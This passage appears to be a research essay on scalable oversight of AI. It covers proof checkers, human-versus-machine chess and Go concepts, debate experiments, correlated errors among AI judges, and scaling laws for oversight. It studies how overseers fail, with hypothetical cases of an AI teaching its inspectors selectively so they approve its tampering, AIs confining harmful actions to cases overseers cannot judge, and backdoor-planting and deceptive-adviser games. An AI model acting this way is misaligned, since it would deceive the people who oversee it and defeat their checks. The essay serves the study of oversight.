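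A proof checker such as Lean does this for arguments of any length. It confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it also gets around the problem of obfuscated arguments. Mathematicians can barely read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but they trust it in large part because it has a computer-checked version.

This helps an overseer with a narrow set of questions. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can judge that correctly without understanding the concepts in the proof. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI's proof was correct, but a reader who thought the theorem covered a fluid with no outside force would have been wrong about what it proved.

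Most decisions about an AI's plans can't be stated formally in this way. For example, nobody can yet write "this drug change is best for the patient" in a form that Lean could check. A reviewer who must also decide what to do with a result needs some of the understanding that Gómez-Serrano found missing, such as knowing which parts matter and what else they affect.

### Do human and machine concepts grow apart?

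People and machines can arrive at many of the same ideas independently. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded humanlike play. Many of these concepts emerged at about the same stage of training, when the program was also rapidly learning about openings.

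Go players seem to have been converging with machines before the machines existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, across human games from the past 300 years, the players' moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more often in later games than in earlier ones. This is what one would expect if any improving player eventually finds certain good ideas.

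In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found signs of divergence from human concepts in a different chess model, a grandmaster-level one with 270 million parameters. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in the model's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They describe the representations in the deeper layers as alien.

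A failure to find human concepts in a layer doesn't show that the layer contains concepts people lack. The deeper layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information about the center once it has been used. Or they may keep that information in a form the researchers' method can't read.

Machines may first learn much of what people know and diverge only once they pass the human level, which would explain how these results fit together. This is consistent with the results of Schut and colleagues, who looked for unfamiliar concepts in the last layers of the network and in positions where late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. But the evidence comes from different programs and measures, and all of it is from board games. Language models learn from human writing, which should give them more of our concepts to begin with, but they may not keep relying on those concepts as further training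 rewards them for solving problems that people can't.

### Does teaching close the gap?

These results can be read as support for the view that overseers mainly lack time. The grandmasters learned something from a few dozen puzzles, Go players improved within two years, and specialists understood a new algorithm in weeks. If people can learn a machine's concept at all, then more learning time can close a gap that looked like a difference in kind. Results from the AI students suggest that well-chosen examples may shorten that time a lot.

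Even if people can learn the concepts an AI model uses, they may not have time to learn them all. Suppose each new model uses 50 concepts that its overseers need but don't have, and each takes 40 hours to learn. Learning them all takes 2,000 hours, or about a working year. If developers release a new model every six months, the overseers will fall further behind with each release. Go programs improved faster than that. A few months after Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against the version that had beaten him.

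The grandmasters were also unusual students. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn what lay just beyond it. Few overseers will be world champions in the field they oversee, and Schut and colleagues think other people might need different teaching.

A more serious problem is that the AI being overseen may also be the teacher. AlphaZero had no reason to mislead anyone, and a player who learned a bad idea from it would soon lose games. But suppose the AI guarding the diamond teaches the inspectors about transistors and leaves out the one effect it uses to corrupt the camera's memory. The inspectors could pass an exam on the whole course. They would then approve the tampering with more confidence than before, because they would believe they understood the electronics.

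Extracting concepts from a model's activations offers some protection because the model doesn't write the lessons. For this reason, a LessWrong post about the AlphaZero work, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects that work to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The post cites Collin Burns's argument that methods which need no human labels should keep working on superhuman systems, at least in typical cases. But with AlphaZero, the researchers could read the program's search to see which lines it preferred, and they could measure whether a concept improved play. Both are harder with a model that gives advice about medicine or computer security.

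The results also cover only the concepts that researchers managed to extract. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that lie along a single direction and could explain a plan on their own, and they acknowledge that other concepts may have a more complicated form or work only in combination. They then discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another AI. Concepts too strange for people to learn would be among the most likely to be missed or discarded in this process.

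Let *q* be the share of a model's unfamiliar concepts that researchers manage to extract, *L* the share of those that people can learn, and *M* the share that people could learn among the rest. The share they could learn overall is

*qL* + (1 − *q*)*M*.

The grandmasters improved on 8 of 13 concepts, so a rough estimate of *L* is 62 percent. If researchers extract a tenth of the concepts, people could learn anywhere from 6 to 96 percent of the total, depending on *M*. The study provides no data on *M*, so testing more grandmasters on the same kind of concept would make the estimate of *L* more precise but would hardly narrow that range.

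## What could replace the time limit in experiments?

AlphaZero was better at chess than the grandmasters, so nobody had to handicap them. For most questions that matter for oversight, no program outmatches human experts, so experimenters usually need a stand-in for an outmatched human. The right choice depends on which of the overseer's weaknesses the method being tested is meant to make up for.

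### Why should a result carry over?

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* proposes that anyone who claims a sandwiching result will generalize should explain how the method offset the overseer's weakness, then argue that the same mechanism would work in the real task.

Its example is an overseer reviewing draft legislation, who has to read the draft, predict its effects if passed, and judge whether those effects serve the legislation's purpose. An AI assistant can do the reading and predicting, so an overseer who skims or can't foresee the effects may still reach a good verdict. But the assistant can't take over judging whether the effects serve the purpose, so it doesn't help an overseer who misjudges which effects matter.

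The project tested this in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gives a clue meant to lead a guesser to as many "good" words as possible and no "bad" ones. The overseers are short programs with deliberate flaws. A "negligent" overseer never checks two of the four bad words. A "biased" overseer checks all four but underrates how strongly the clue suggests two of them.

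In the consultancy condition, the model lists the words it expects the clue to prompt the guesser to pick, and the overseer accepts or rejects the list. The two flawed overseers, one negligent and one biased, were each right 71 percent of the time. The project then added a second model that criticizes the list by naming a bad word the guesser might pick. This raised the negligent overseer's accuracy to 91 percent, matching an overseer with no flaws, but raised the biased overseer's only to 72 percent. When the project also rewarded the first model for fooling the overseer, criticism raised the negligent overseer's accuracy from 67 to 91 percent and left the biased overseer's at 65 percent.

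The simulation is not evidence about people, because the programmers built this pattern in when they coded which flaws each method can cover. It does make the distinction between negligent and biased overseers precise. A negligent overseer resembles a rushed reader, who can judge a word once somebody points to it, while a biased one resembles the inspector who looks straight at the corrupted voltages and sees nothing unusual.

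A method that helps people who have only 90 seconds with a story may work just by pointing them to the right passage. This could plausibly also help a reviewer who has to find one dangerous line in 40,000 lines of code, but not one who has to assess a plan that rests on an unfamiliar idea.

An experimenter can show some of the rushed judges only the decisive passage to check how much of their difficulty comes from searching for it. If these judges do about as well as people with unlimited time, the time limit mainly tested searching.

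### Seven stand-ins compared

The table sets the time limit beside six alternatives.

| Stand-in | Kind of gap | Source of the right answer | Cost | Main mismatch with the real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Time | Anyone who finishes the text | Low | The judge recognizes the evidence once somebody points to it |
| Hidden text | Access | Anyone who has the text | Low | One genuine quotation may settle the question |
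| Non-experts checked by experts | Knowledge and skill, some concepts | Experts | High | People already know how to teach the missing ideas |
| Weaker AI model as judge | Knowledge and skill | Any test with known answers | Very low | Judge and debaters learned from similar data |
| Tool for the debaters only | Depends on the tool | Any test with known answers | Very low | The judge understands what the tool does |
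| People advised by a game program | Skill, some concepts | A stronger program | Moderate | The game has complete rules and an agreed goal |
| People judging machine-checked proofs | Skill, some concepts | A proof checker | Moderate | Few real decisions have a formal statement |

Hiding the text shares a weakness with the time limit. In both designs, an adviser can succeed just by finding the right lines. Elasky and colleagues attribute some of debate's gains in hidden-text experiments to retrieving evidence rather than to better checking.

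Non-experts are a closer match for an overseer outmatched by an AI. In GPQA, non-experts did little better than guessing even with full access to the web and half an hour per question, so a method that helped them would have to do more than find a passage. This design is expensive because specialists have to write the questions and check one another's answers.

This approach is also limited because the aim, as Michael put it in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is to raise non-experts' performance only to that of experts. A debater who explains organic chemistry to a layperson can draw on textbooks, standard examples and a vocabulary that teachers have refined over generations, but none of these would exist for a concept an AI had developed itself. Success with non-experts is therefore better evidence about ideas people already teach than about ideas no human has had.

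### A calculator for one side

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, created a capability gap by giving some of the AI debaters a calculator that the judge, GPT-4o mini, could not use. The questions were school mathematics problems.

The type of gap depends on the tool. A calculator mostly saves time, because a person could do the same sums on paper. If the debaters could run a simulation of how a drug binds to a protein and the judge could not, the judge would have an access gap that working on paper could not close. The judge in this experiment was also a weaker model than some of the debaters, so it is hard to tell how much the calculator contributed.

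The more useful part for other experiments may be the way they scored the results. They argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong measure, because a judge who believes everything an honest AI says will be very accurate with no oversight at all. In their trials on such problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 percent of the time. They measured instead how much better an AI does by telling the truth:

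*score difference = log p<sub>true</sub> − log p<sub>false</sub>*,

where *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero.

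By this measure debate gave the strongest incentive to be truthful, and consultancy did worse than a judge working alone. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and one judge model. It also relied on models that were told to argue for false answers, and these may behave quite differently from an AI that has its own reasons to deceive.

### How similar are AI judges to the models they judge?

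Weaker AI models are the cheapest judges, and a researcher can collect thousands of verdicts from them overnight. Kenton and colleagues used them explicitly as stand-ins for people, but a weak model is not necessarily like a person who knows less.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested whether the chess program Stockfish plays more like a weak human when it looks fewer moves ahead. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted the moves of even fairly weak players better than the weaker versions did. Limiting a program's search is roughly like giving it less time, so the result counts against both the search-limited program and the rushed human as stand-ins, because taking thinking time away from a strong player does not produce a weak player's mistakes.

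Language models pose a further problem, because the judge and the debaters have usually trained on much of the same text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would explain. They called the measure CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

*κ = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)*.

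Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, averaged over all the questions. It is calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options. The other term, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose each model is right on 80 percent of four-option questions and always puts all its probability on one option. Unrelated models would both be right 64 percent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 65.3 percent. If the two models actually agree on 80 percent of questions, *κ* is about 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

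Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

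Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. A weak judge without help has to grade by its own answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues also showed that such a judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

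Shared training between the judge and a debater can make an oversight method look worse or better than it is. The method looks worse when the judge shares a debater's false belief and so approves a mistake that a person might have caught. It looks better when the judge follows an argument that would have lost a person, because the judge and debater share a concept that people lack. These researchers measured shared errors but not shared concepts, so their results can't show which distortion is larger.

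Adding more AI judges does less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*,

which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models. Nor does a different type of AI judge necessarily solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and two specialized grading models, although disagreement among the human raters may account for some of the overlap.

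Researchers could choose AI judges that differ as much as possible from the debaters and report how similar they are. That would reduce the shared errors, but a judge can differ from the debaters without being more like a person. Researchers would learn more by giving people and AI judges the same debates, as Carro and colleagues did, and checking whether both get the same ones wrong.

### Can one scale measure the gap?

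If overseers differ from AIs mainly in degree, it should be possible to measure the difference and predict when oversight will fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by putting AI overseers and the AIs they oversee on one Elo scale. They took each model's general ability score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

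They expected skill at any particular oversight task to follow a curve with two plateaus. If *g* is general ability, skill is

- *s*<sub>1</sub>, when *g* is below a threshold *g*<sub>1</sub>;
- *s*<sub>1</sub> + *α*(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>), when *g* is between *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>;
- *s*<sub>2</sub>, when *g* is above *g*<sub>2</sub>.

Skill at a game stays flat at low levels of general ability, then rises by *α* points for each extra point of ability, then levels off. A toddler learning chess is on the lower plateau, where being slightly cleverer doesn't help, and two perfect tic-tac-toe players are on the upper one. The overseer and the player being overseen have separate curves, and the difference between their skills determines the overseer's chance of winning.

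The researchers fitted these curves to four games, including debate and backdoor detection in code. They then predicted what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which oversaw a stronger one still, until the chain reached a model 400 points above the first overseer. Every step had to succeed. With the best number of steps, the predicted success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and 9.4 to 13.5 percent for the other games.

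Debate's lead is much less impressive than it looks because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. At this gap, debate improves on a coin toss by less than two percentage points. The prediction also extends the fitted lines some way beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 rating points apart.

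An overseer is on the lower plateau because they have too little general ability, so the plateau does not represent a missing concept. A cleverer physician in 1820 would still not have known about bacterial infection, which an average medical student today knows about, and no position on the scale represents that difference.

A single rating can also hide a missing concept because it averages over many cases. Suppose one overseer reaches the right verdict 90 percent of the time. A second is equally accurate except on the 5 percent of cases that require a concept they lack, where they can only guess. Their overall accuracy is 88 percent. An accuracy of *p* corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 log<sub>10</sub>(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points, so the two ratings differ by only about 36 points. But if an AI confined its harmful actions to those cases, the second overseer's accuracy would fall to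 50 percent while the first's stayed at 90, a difference of 382 points.

The backdoor game shows how one score can mix abilities. More capable models earned higher ratings for planting backdoors, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to get past the overseer than one from a weaker model. To find a concept gap, researchers would need to group the cases by the ideas they require and score each group separately, much as Schut and colleagues did with their chess puzzles.

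### Answer keys beyond human ability

Sandwiching normally needs experts who are better than the AI, but in games a still stronger program can grade the moves instead. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed giving people advice from one of two superhuman chess programs, one designed to help them win and the other to make them lose. The players wouldn't know which program was advising them.

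*Deception Chess* describes a small trial of a similar idea with people as the advisers. A weak player faced a computer with advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The player won and found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of good ones, but was 70 percent confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar once invented a worry about a trapped queen, but the danger turned out to be real and the warning may have saved the game. Oversight therefore succeeded if measured by wins but failed if measured by whom the player trusted. The organizer ran only two such games and thought the difference in skill was too small.

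Larger experiments with beginners are feasible. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020), 68 people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts each played nine games a day for three days. Some received suggested moves, and others also received a reason for each one. The players had no help in the first and last three games of each day, so the experiment could separate what they had learned from what they had copied. Adding deceptive advice to this design would test people who are outmatched even with plenty of time.

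Mathematics can supply even harder questions. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. It produced 152,005 labels for 10,634 proofs with no human annotation, so how hard the questions can be depends on the AI prover's ability rather than on which experts are available. The labels were made to train AI verifiers, but an experimenter could also give such proofs to mathematicians and let two AIs debate whether a step is valid. Lean's labels would provide a reliable answer even when none of the mathematicians could find the flaw.

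People still need to check the answer key. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs accepted by Lean because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. In another case, a reviewer noticed that a theorem held only trivially, because the only object it described was the zero function.

### Tasks on which experts disagree

Some of the judgments that AI developers most need have no answer key of either kind. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success, so that reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognizing a bus in a photograph, are easy to supervise. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals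 about whether the next real model will deceive its developers.

An experimenter could use the majority opinion of experts as the answer key. But if the experts share a mistake, judges who make the same mistake will score higher. Suppose the majority is wrong on 30 percent of yes-or-no questions. A judge who answers every question correctly would score 70 percent, while one who always agrees with the majority would score 100. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travels through. By this measure, an oversight method that led people to doubt the aether in 1880 would have looked like a failure.

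Combining such judgments is also a fuzzy task. Ten research papers that all find a new model safe may rest on one shared assumption, which would make them weaker evidence than ten independent papers, just as ten similar judges provide weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-written safety assessments to drift towards unfamiliar concepts. Reviewers would then face a concept gap on a question that already had no agreed answer.

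Two proposed substitutes for the time limit use problems with known answers. One uses tasks that are easy for experts to supervise but hard for non-experts, so it has the same ceiling as other experiments with non-experts. The other uses research problems that people solved after an AI model's training data ends, so the experimenter knows the result but the model doesn't. Any human judges must not have heard the result either. Because this second method includes only problems that people managed to solve, it probably leaves out those where a missing concept would have stopped them.

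A partial answer key can help when the necessary knowledge exists but no single person has all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy from "complementary labels", which identify a wrong answer instead of the right one. A heart specialist may not know what a patient has but can say that it isn't heart disease. In the simplest case, each question has *K* options and the experts rule out one wrong option at random. If the AI chooses the option they ruled out in a share *m* of cases, its accuracy is

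1 − (*K* − 1)*m*.

With four options and a match in 10 percent of cases, the AI is right 70 percent of the time. This works even if nobody knows all the right answers, but each question must have a right answer, and the experts must be right about the options they exclude.

Comparing a stand-in's predictions with the results of real oversight would be a more direct test. Drug researchers can similarly compare animal experiments with later trials in people. Oversight researchers can't yet make that comparison, because Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production. A lab that started using one could record the overseers' verdicts and, where events later settled the question, check whether they were right. Harm that nobody noticed would still be missing from the record.
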